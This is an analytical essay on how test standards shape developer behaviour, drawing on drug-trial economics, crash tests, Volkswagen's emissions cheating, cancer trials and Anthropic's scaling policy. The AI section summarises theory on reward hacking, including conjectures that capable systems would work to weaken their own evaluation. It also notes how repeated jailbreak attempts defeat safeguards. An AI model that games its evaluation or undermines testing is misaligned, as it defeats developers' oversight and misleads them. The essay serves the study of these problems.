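So far, a better test result has always required more real work. But tests sometimes give wrong results, and a developer may profit from these errors. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with a hypothetical drug trial, in which the company knows whether its drug works but the regulator does not. The trial costs $10 million. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, and an effective one has an 80% chance.

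If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a useless drug can expect 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million from a trial that costs twice as much, so it stays away. If approval is worth $1 billion, it can expect $50 million, and running the trial makes an average profit of $40 million. In general, a company gains by submitting a product it knows to be bad when

p × R > C,

where p is the false-pass rate, R the reward for passing and C the cost of the test. The same test can therefore deter bad products in a small market and fail to deter them in a large one. Bates and colleagues calculate that if useless drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1, and companies submit them all, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

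A regulator can restore the deterrent with a stricter test. At a false-pass rate of 0.5%, the maker of a useless drug can expect to earn $5 million on average from the billion-dollar market, which is again less than the cost of the trial. But a stricter test also fails more good products. If the trial stays the same size and its results follow a normal distribution, the effective drug's chance of passing drops from 80% to about 46%.

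Bates and colleagues also applied the rule to simplified versions of American drug approval, with trials costing $50 million in total. For a drug worth $10 billion if approved, a company that submitted a placebo would lose $44 million on average when the regulator requires two successful trials. The company would earn $444 million on average if the regulator required only one success in two trials, which is looser than its usual practice. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and punishment for knowingly testing a useless drug.

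For an AI developer, R is the difference that passing makes to its profits. C may be very small because government institutes help developers for free, so the developer's main costs are staff time and delay. Any deterrent then has to come from the consequences of failing. If a failed test costs the developer an additional penalty F, submitting a bad product is profitable only when pR is greater than C + (1 − p)F. In the billion-dollar example, F would have to be at least $42 million to deter submission. AISI can publish a bad result, but no one knows whether that would cost a developer so much.

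Few AI developers would know for certain that their model was unsafe. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) assumed that companies have private beliefs about their product rather than certainty, and checked their theory against public data on drug approvals. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) makes the related point that a regulator's error rate depends not only on the test but also on what companies already know and how they feel about risk.

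Uncertainty matters a lot in the $100 million market. If a company believes its product has a chance q of being good, it expects to pass with probability 0.05 + 0.75q, so the trial is profitable on average if q exceeds about 7%. Most developers are presumably more confident than that, so the cost of testing would not deter them. A developer that is unsure whether its model is safe ought to have it tested, so doing this isn't dishonest. But the testing body can't assume that developers have already screened out their dangerous models, which makes its false-pass rate more important.

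### Repeated attempts

Now suppose the developer can run the test privately as often as it likes and show the testing body only the best result. The chance that an unsafe model passes at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a false-pass rate of 5% and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Repeating the test wouldn't help the developer in the $100 million market if each attempt still cost $10 million, because each would bring in only $5 million on average. Cheap repetition is the problem, because if the $10 million pays for setup and further runs cost almost nothing, ten attempts bring in about $40 million on average. That is a profit of about $30 million on a product that wasn't worth submitting once.

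When repeating the test costs little, the developer also has less incentive to make the model safe. With one attempt, a safe model has an 80% chance of passing and an unsafe one has a 5% chance, so making the model safe is worth $75 million to the developer. With ten attempts, the safe model is almost certain to pass at least once and the unsafe one has a 40% chance, which reduces that value to $60 million. With fifty attempts, the unsafe model's chance rises to 92%, and the value falls to about $8 million. A developer that can repeat the test without limit therefore has little financial reason to pay for safety research, even if the test is quite accurate on a single attempt.

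These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Asking the same model the same 101 questions again will give nearly the same score, but scores vary more by chance with a new group of novices or a retrained version of the model. If the attempts are partly related, the probability of a false pass after ten would usually be between 5% and 40%. A tester who knew about all ten could keep the overall rate near 5% by requiring each attempt to meet a 0.5% standard, but a tester who sees only one result can't make this correction.

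The formula also applies to attacks on safeguards. If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who tries ten will succeed about 40% of the time. A developer that reports only the success rate per attempt makes its safeguards look much stronger than they are against a persistent attacker. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that evaluators report results for a number of attempts fixed in advance.

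Even a developer that hides nothing can gain an advantage by choosing when to stop a trial. If it checks the results of a novice trial after every batch of participants and stops as soon as they look good, an ordinary 5% test will pass bad products more than 5% of the time. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, worked out which rewards developers cannot exploit this way. They build on Bates and colleagues' use of e-values, which are scores for the strength of evidence that average at most 1 when the product is bad. They use a running version of the score that keeps this property no matter when the developer stops.

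The chance that a bad product's running score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Suppose it costs $10 million to enter, and the regulator lets a company earn $100 million once its score reaches 20 and another $500 million once it reaches 100. A bad product can expect at most

$100 million / 20 + $500 million / 100 = $10 million,

so its maker can't make a profit on average, no matter when it stops. A staged release of an AI model could work along these lines. But the guarantee covers only evidence that the developer gathers after it has entered the scheme, so private rehearsals mustn't count towards the score. The regulator would also have to limit what the developer earns at each stage, and no standard now in force for AI does that.

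### When the AI system is the agent

Developers also set their own tests during training, rewarding an AI system for outputs that score well. The system may learn to raise its score without doing what the developer wanted, a problem researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to the developer and its AI system, with the system in the employee's place. This matters for evidence standards because a developer that trains its model against an imitation of an outside test gives the model the same incentive that the outside test gives the developer.

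Wang and Huang suppose that an output has many separate qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the system has a fixed amount of effort to divide among them all. The system behaves as if it were maximising quality using weights that blend the evaluation's with those that reflect what the designer wants. It therefore gives too little weight to any quality the evaluation leaves out.

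A system might divide its effort between two equally valuable qualities, each of which improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only one of them and gives it its true weight. If the system's objective is half true value and half evaluation score, it puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality and 20% into the other. The designer would have wanted an even split, but this large shift in effort makes the output only about 5% worse overall, because extra effort on either quality has diminishing returns.

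Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little effort into every quality the evaluation leaves out, and that the designer ends up worse off. The proof assumes that the ideal division gives some effort to every quality. The result is not very surprising, because the assumptions already give the omitted qualities too little weight. They also assume the total effort is fixed, which rules out extra effort on measured qualities coming from somewhere harmless, though they acknowledge that an omitted quality can benefit from effort on a related one.

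Their other main proof concerns agents that use several tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent can combine them badly. If every pair adds one, 10 tools have at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools have at least 5,050. An evaluator who can check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang show that coverage falls towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They also claim that reward hacking becomes steadily more severe as a result, but this doesn't follow from the proof, which counts all qualities equally even though the unchecked pairs might hardly matter.

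Some of Wang and Huang's further results look less well supported. They propose an index that should predict, before release, which qualities a system will favour, but their ranking of qualities by effort holds only if all of them are equally important. They also claim that any quality the evaluation overweights will get too much effort, which is not always true. Suppose three qualities matter equally, and the evaluation gives the first 1.1 times its true weight, the second ten times, and the third none. With the same half-and-half blend and square-root returns, the first quality gets about 3% of the effort instead of a third, because the second gets nearly all of it. They offer an intuition but no proof for another result, that wider evaluation and better training reinforce each other.

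Wang and Huang present their most alarming ideas as conjectures. They suggest that above some level of ability, a system would start working to make its evaluation less effective, and that a more capable system could then serve its designer worse than a weaker one. The argument also assumes that evaluation never covers more as systems become more capable, and they have not verified one of its necessary steps. They did not test the proofs' predictions or the conjectures experimentally.

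Real AI systems also may not behave much like maximisers of their evaluation. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never fully achieves its objective, because a model can't represent every possible solution, learns from limited data, and stops training before it reaches the best solution available. They still expect a gap between intended and actual behaviour to cause serious failures under strong optimisation. If they are right about training, a system may neglect a quality for reasons unrelated to how its designer weighted the evaluation, which makes Wang and Huang's theory harder to test. A flattering chatbot, for example, fits the theory's prediction, but as Ulurmak and Kurban warn in their discussion of Goodhart's law, a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism behind it.

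### How strong is the incentive in practice?

The reward of 0.5 in the worked example is half of what measured work was already worth to the developer. Voluntary testing probably offers a much smaller reward, since a developer can still release its model after a bad result. With a reward of 0.05, measured work rises only from 0.67 to 0.73 and unmeasured work falls from 0.67 to 0.63. An outsider would struggle to detect such a small shift. The incentive should be stronger under the EU Code, where a bad result can stop a release.

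Developers also have commercial reasons to work on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which businesses that build on an AI system bear some of the costs when it proves unsafe, so its provider can charge more for a safer one. Audits and fines raise safety investment further in this model, but also reduce profits and might slow adoption. If customers pay for safety, a and b are already substantial and a testing body's reward is a modest addition.

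Customers may not pay for the right safety work, though. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build products with AI agents, found that they were more willing to act on a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption or a client's needs. Customers would fund little research on dangers they never encounter, so such research may already be scarce before any testing body gets involved. The developers in the study also lacked reliable ways to tell whether their protections worked. A good outside test gives such a company useful information as well as a source of reward, and may improve safety work it already wanted to do.

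Many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory allows for this because it assumes that employees will do some work without extra pay, which is why a flat wage can be the best contract. In the small model, stronger convictions mean larger values of a and b. If both double to 2, the developer starts with 1.33 units of unmeasured work, and the reward of 0.5 cuts this to 1.00. The loss is still 0.33 units, but it is now a quarter of the unmeasured work instead of half. A developer that values safety more will therefore do more unmeasured work, but the reward will still reduce it. The two losses are equal because of the simple cost function, and they may differ for a real company.

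A developer may also respond to a standard that doesn't exist yet. Research teams take time to build, so a company that expects a new rule has reason to start early. If it sees a 40% chance of a rule with a reward of 0.5, the expected reward is 0.2, which is enough to raise measured work to 0.93 and cut unmeasured work to 0.53. The response will be weaker if the developer can't predict which evidence the rule will admit. Illinois has removed much of that uncertainty by tying its audits to the developer's own framework. As soon as a company drafts that framework, it could start to favour work that an auditor can verify. Most of the change would then happen before the first audit, and a comparison of the company's research just before and just after that audit would miss it.

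## What happened when other industries were tested to a fixed standard?

Carmakers and drug companies have worked to fixed tests for decades, so researchers have been able to study how they responded and compare test results with outcomes outside the test, such as road deaths or how long cancer patients lived. Nobody can make that comparison yet for the worst dangers of AI, so these older cases are some of the best evidence on whether a standard redirects a company's effort.

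### Crash tests and the passenger side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by insurers, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its original frontal test, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. By 2012 almost every car earned a good rating, but people were still dying in those cars. IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured the driver were small-overlap crashes, in which only a front corner hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole. These impacts often miss the main beams that absorb a crash. IIHS therefore added a test in which only 25% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the driver's side. At first about 10% of tested cars earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

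Carmakers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. In *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014) found that carmakers had reinforced the occupant compartment, fitted energy-absorbing fenders, or added parts that make the car slide sideways on impact.

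The test covered only the driver's side, however. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on that side. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure intruded 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and a door came open.

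The engineers removed the bumper covers to see what the makers had changed. The RAV4 and Nissan Rogue visibly differed between the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their passenger sides also gave way much further than their driver's sides. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) suggests that the makers had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side, a difference that isn't visible.

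The headline result of one in seven somewhat overstates this one-sidedness, because only four of the seven SUVs had a clear structural difference between their two sides. The other three had similar structures on both sides. The Buick Encore missed a good rating only because a dummy's head slid between two airbags, and IIHS acknowledges that the small differences in the Honda CR-V and the Tucson could be normal variation between tests.

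A smaller check gives more reason to think that the test caused the gap. The engineers also ran the older 40% test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the right-hand side of the car, where their drivers sit, so a company that sells worldwide has to make both sides strong. IIHS was the only organisation running the small-overlap test. The RAV4's passenger side was strong in the 40% crash but weak in the small-overlap crash, which nobody had been testing on that side. Two cars are a small sample, but no other explanation seems to fit as well.

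The study documents real improvement, but mostly on the driver's side, which the ratings measured. The makers were not cheating, since the driver-side ratings were accurate and IIHS had encouraged them to fix that side first if that meant they could improve more vehicles sooner. It is also unclear whether they reallocated work away from the passenger side. Nothing in the study suggests that passenger sides had become weaker, and the makers might not have strengthened them even if IIHS had never introduced the test.

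IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. For the 2018 model year, a car needed at least an acceptable result on that side to win the top IIHS award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure. IIHS had warned the industry more than a year earlier that it might add the rating, so some makers may have acted before it arrived, but others did not. Ford had reinforced only the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year, and the car got a poor passenger-side rating, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). By 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

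The improvement also seems to have saved drivers' lives. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash, controlling for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% was not statistically significant. Federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash, and the effect in small-overlap crashes alone is probably larger. The work needed to raise a car from acceptable to good seems to have added very little protection.

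There is much less evidence of a benefit to passengers. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that better driver-side results had saved about 3,600 lives by 2024, and better passenger-side results about 185. It associates a good passenger-side rating with a 3% lower death rate among people wearing seat belts and a 16% lower rate among people without them. It also assumes that the share of good-rated cars would never have risen without the tests, and so credits the tests with every later improvement. IIHS's own researchers produced both studies, and no published study of the passenger-side rating controls for drivers' characteristics.

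Rear-seat protection followed the same pattern. In cars from the 2007 model year onward, the risk of a fatal injury is 46% higher for belted people in the back than in the front, according to IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs*. This is because carmakers had improved seat belts and other restraints only in the front, where IIHS put its dummies, and not because the back seat had become more dangerous. When IIHS added a dummy in the second row, nine midsize SUVs earned marginal or poor ratings.

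### Volkswagen's test mode

In an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a set sequence of speeds. A car's computer can tell the test from ordinary driving, for instance because the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the test and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA alleged that the software was in about 482,000 American cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years (Automotive Fleet, *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs*, 2015).

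Volkswagen's software served only to pass the test. It made the laboratory result useless as a guide to the cars' emissions on the road, whereas Toyota's reinforcement protected the driver in real crashes. Volkswagen had fitted controls that could meet the standard, so a closer inspection of the hardware might not have revealed anything wrong.

Measuring the same pollutant in different conditions exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use. The cars included a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat, according to Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015). The EPA and California's air regulator then demanded an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only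 during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes.

The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on September 18, 2015. A week later it told manufacturers that it was adding checks for software like Volkswagen's to its confirmatory testing, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). By then Volkswagen had put the software in seven model years of cars. The case shows how long a company can game a fixed, predictable test that has the force of law, but we can't tell from one case how many companies do so.

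### Cancer trials and the wait for evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally wants proof that a new cancer drug lengthens patients' lives. Getting that proof takes much longer if most patients in the trial would live for another decade without the drug than if most would die within a year or two. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A private company funded a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had already spread, and the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer was still confined to one place.

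A company has good reason to avoid an 18-year trial. It usually files for a patent when it discovers a drug, and the patent lasts 20 years, so a long trial uses up most of the time it can sell the drug without competition. Managers may also care too much about short-term profits. Budish and colleagues did not try to work out which of these matters more.

One study matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread, who have a five-year survival rate of about 10%. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, whose rate is about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the whole sample, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients made little difference.

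This pattern alone doesn't show that slow evidence deters research, because early cancers might be harder to treat with drugs, or patients might be less willing to pay for treatment. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as blood cell counts that stand in for survival. Among the drugs whose approval records they could check, 92% of those for blood cancers were approved on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% of the others.

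The shortage of research on longer-lived patients disappeared where companies didn't have to wait for survival data, which suggests that the wait was the deterrent. Blood cancers, where companies can use a surrogate measure instead, also had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. But where patients die quickly and a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study, because they should then have had more trials there too.

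Society also benefits from faster trials, so some preference for them is reasonable. Publicly funded research gives a rough idea of how much. For every 10-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and the number of privately funded ones by about 13%. The registry did not record a sponsor for about half the trials, so this comparison is weaker than the one with blood cancers. But the history of prevention drugs supports it. All six that the FDA had approved relied on either a surrogate or a publicly funded trial. For example, the FDA approved cervical cancer vaccines using infection with the virus that causes the cancer as a surrogate for the cancer itself.

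*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a later study of cancer trials, claims to contradict these findings because companies sponsor many trials for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, which have high survival rates. This isn't a strong objection, because those cancers are very common and would attract companies anyway. Budish and colleagues also found the same relationship when they compared stages of the same cancer and after adjusting for market size.

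Research on blood cancers seems to have helped patients live longer. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers it improved mainly for the deadliest. If survival had improved for other cancers as it did for blood cancers, Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million years.

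Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of reallocation. No company had to deceive anyone, and the approved drugs may all work as well as their trials suggested. But the evidence covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show that any particular company moved scientists between projects. The case also gives reason to doubt that better evidence standards would prevent the problem, because the FDA was asking for the most valid evidence there is, and that evidence took longer to collect for some patients than for others.

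Surrogates shorten the wait, but they can fail to predict survival. Prostate cancer patients with more advanced disease tend to have higher levels of a protein called PSA, but the protein doesn't drive the cancer, so a drug could lower PSA without helping anyone live longer. Budish and colleagues assume a perfect surrogate when they argue that surrogates benefit society, and they warn that an invalid one could attract more research without saving lives. Reliability also varies between cancers. The time before a tumour grows is a plausible guide to survival in colorectal cancer but a poor one in breast cancer.

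Some researchers think companies already rely on surrogates too much, even for blood cancers. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* found that only 12% of blood-cancer trials used overall survival as their main measure, compared with 35% of trials for solid tumours. The researchers accept that patients' long survival may explain the difference but doubt that it justifies it. As a compromise, the FDA has been able since 1992 to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, on condition that the company runs a further study after approval. The FDA can withdraw the drug if the benefit doesn't appear.

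### How far the comparison with AI holds

As with AI testing, no law required a good rating in the crash tests. IIHS changed car design by publishing simple grades that buyers could compare, and carmakers can't keep a poor rating out of the newspapers. AI testing bodies have less of this power because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

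One-sided reinforcement also has a counterpart in AI. A developer might train its model thoroughly to refuse questions about virology, which testers ask about, and do much less about a danger that testers don't cover. This could matter more than it did for cars, because people who want to misuse a model will look for its weaknesses, while car crashes are usually accidental.

AI models change much faster than cars. IIHS can apply one rating to every vehicle with the same structure, and it rated only the driver's side for five years before adding the passenger's. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. A developer can fix a newly tested weakness much sooner than a carmaker can redesign a frame, but it can tune a model to the test just as quickly. Such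 frequent changes also make it harder to learn whether the test was any good. Teoh and Monfort could study crashes from 2012 to 2020, and the cars kept the same structure after they were sold.

The biggest difference is that AI has no settled measure of harm. IIHS chose the small-overlap test by studying how people had died in crashes, and later checked the ratings against deaths. The West Virginia researchers could measure the same gas on the road that the EPA measured in the laboratory. Cancer researchers trust blood counts because they have compared them with how long patients lived. No one can compare a model's virology score with the number of biological attacks it has helped cause. The score is an unvalidated surrogate, and it may prove more like PSA than like a blood count. Researchers might be able to validate tests of hacking ability sooner, because cyberattacks are common.

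Drug companies and Volkswagen also had much more at stake in their tests than most AI developers do. A drug that fails its trial can't go on sale, and Volkswagen had to pass to sell its cars legally. Because most AI testing is voluntary, a developer has less reason to cheat as Volkswagen did, but also less reason to make the real improvements that carmakers made. The cancer trials may still be a useful guide even without a legal requirement, because the delay kept companies away. AI developers replace their models so often that a two-year safety study might finish after the model it examined had been withdrawn.

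## Have evidence standards changed what AI developers work on?

In the best-documented case in AI, a developer set the standard for itself. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The RSP based the protections Anthropic had to put around a model on evidence of what the model could do. It set several capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A model that reached a threshold needed a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until these measures had made the risk acceptable.

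The policy put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the stricter level applied to a model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. An unclear result therefore meant more protections and more expense. Anthropic responded by seeking better evidence and by building the protections anyway.

### The protections of May 2025

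In October 2024, Anthropic described the protections it was building for ASL-3, in a plan it still publishes in its record of changes to the RSP (Anthropic, 2026). Classifiers would screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring would check for anything they missed, and staff would quickly patch new jailbreaks. The company later judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need these protections. It went ahead with them because it expected a later model to reach the threshold, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025). In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model required it.

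The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed its new safeguards against misuse only for these weapons, and mainly to stop jailbreaks that work across many questions. It acknowledged that the classifiers needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are so large that stealing them under this limit would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

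Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak without its RSP. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the latest revision of its RSP.

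The policy also helped after the research was done. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep their running costs low, other staff had to handle customer complaints, and companies that sell access to Anthropic's models had to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership made it easier to get their help. Anthropic also published a report on how it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky recalls that when someone later proposed relaxing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

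This is good evidence that a standard can produce protections that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Karnofsky saw many of the decisions, and the October 2024 plan confirms that the work began months before Anthropic released a model under ASL-3. But he and the company both have an interest in showing that the policy achieved something. Anthropic had other reasons to build the classifiers, too. A biological attack aided by its model would have been disastrous for the company, and many of its staff worry about that danger anyway.

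Anthropic (2026) also claims some credit for other companies' behaviour. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP, and some developers later introduced classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic's example may well have helped, but METR was promoting such policies at the time, and governments were taking a strong interest in AI risk. Developers could also have introduced the later classifiers because their models had improved, which would have given them all the same reason to act.

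Karnofsky is much less sure that Anthropic worked on the right things. He doubts whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few subjects was worth all the attention it got, and he concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful. On security, he says ASL-3 led the company to focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. He worries that the company neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

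That comes close to an insider admitting that effort was reallocated. It is more credible because Karnofsky had argued for the focus on weights. But he also says the policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, so the neglected work may have grown too, though more slowly than it should have. He gives no figures for either kind of work.

Anthropic sometimes changed the standard instead of the work. The first RSP required tests every three months. The company finished one round three days late, found that the extra time had produced better tests, and extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it also narrowed the security requirement to exclude sophisticated insiders. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the requirement meant, and stopping skilled employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available.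 Both changes may have been sensible, but a developer under an outside standard would have had to persuade someone else to make them.

### Reasons not to find a danger

The higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, motivated staff less. The RSP said little about them, but people generally took them to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protections by then without pausing development or slowing it drastically. He says the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon.

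The policy also gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models were not dangerous. If it declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, agree that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed.

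A company could choose its research well and run its tests honestly, and still be biased when it decides what an ambiguous result means. This problem is distinct from both reallocation and building to the test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, the noisier a measurement is, the less should depend on it. This suggests that the RSP was vulnerable because Anthropic had attached its most expensive requirements to questions that its tests could not settle.

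In one such judgement, in February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case identifying the main risks from a model that pursues its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule the threshold out with confidence and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

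Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a much higher one. To reach it, a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Williams and Freund point out that the company also dropped its commitment to produce the affirmative case. Anthropic may have been avoiding an admission with burdensome consequences. Or it may have been careful, found that it couldn't measure the old threshold, and started publishing the more useful evidence without waiting to settle whether a model had crossed it. Outsiders have trouble telling which explanation is right because Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted the results and wrote the rule.

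### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help governments and other companies agree on when AI had become dangerous. Its models now pass most of its quick and easy biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but says that the results remain ambiguous and that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

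*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in the same month, shows how this can happen. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 used the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them no technical help, and they had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

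The main measure was success in all three core tasks. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded, a difference well within what chance would produce. The ratio of the success rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how a standard defines meaningful help. In percentage points, the same data give an interval from about −9 to +6, though this is rough because so few people succeeded. These models would therefore pass a rule against adding 10 percentage points to a novice's success rate, but not a rule against doubling it. The choice of rule matters most when few novices succeed without help, which is often the case for the most dangerous tasks.

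Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Far fewer people succeeded than they had expected, and at the actual rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The study was unusually large and careful, so a developer could not have got a clear answer just by following good practice.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because attendance could have depended on how the work was going. The models' users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but that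 count overstates the evidence because someone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones too. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

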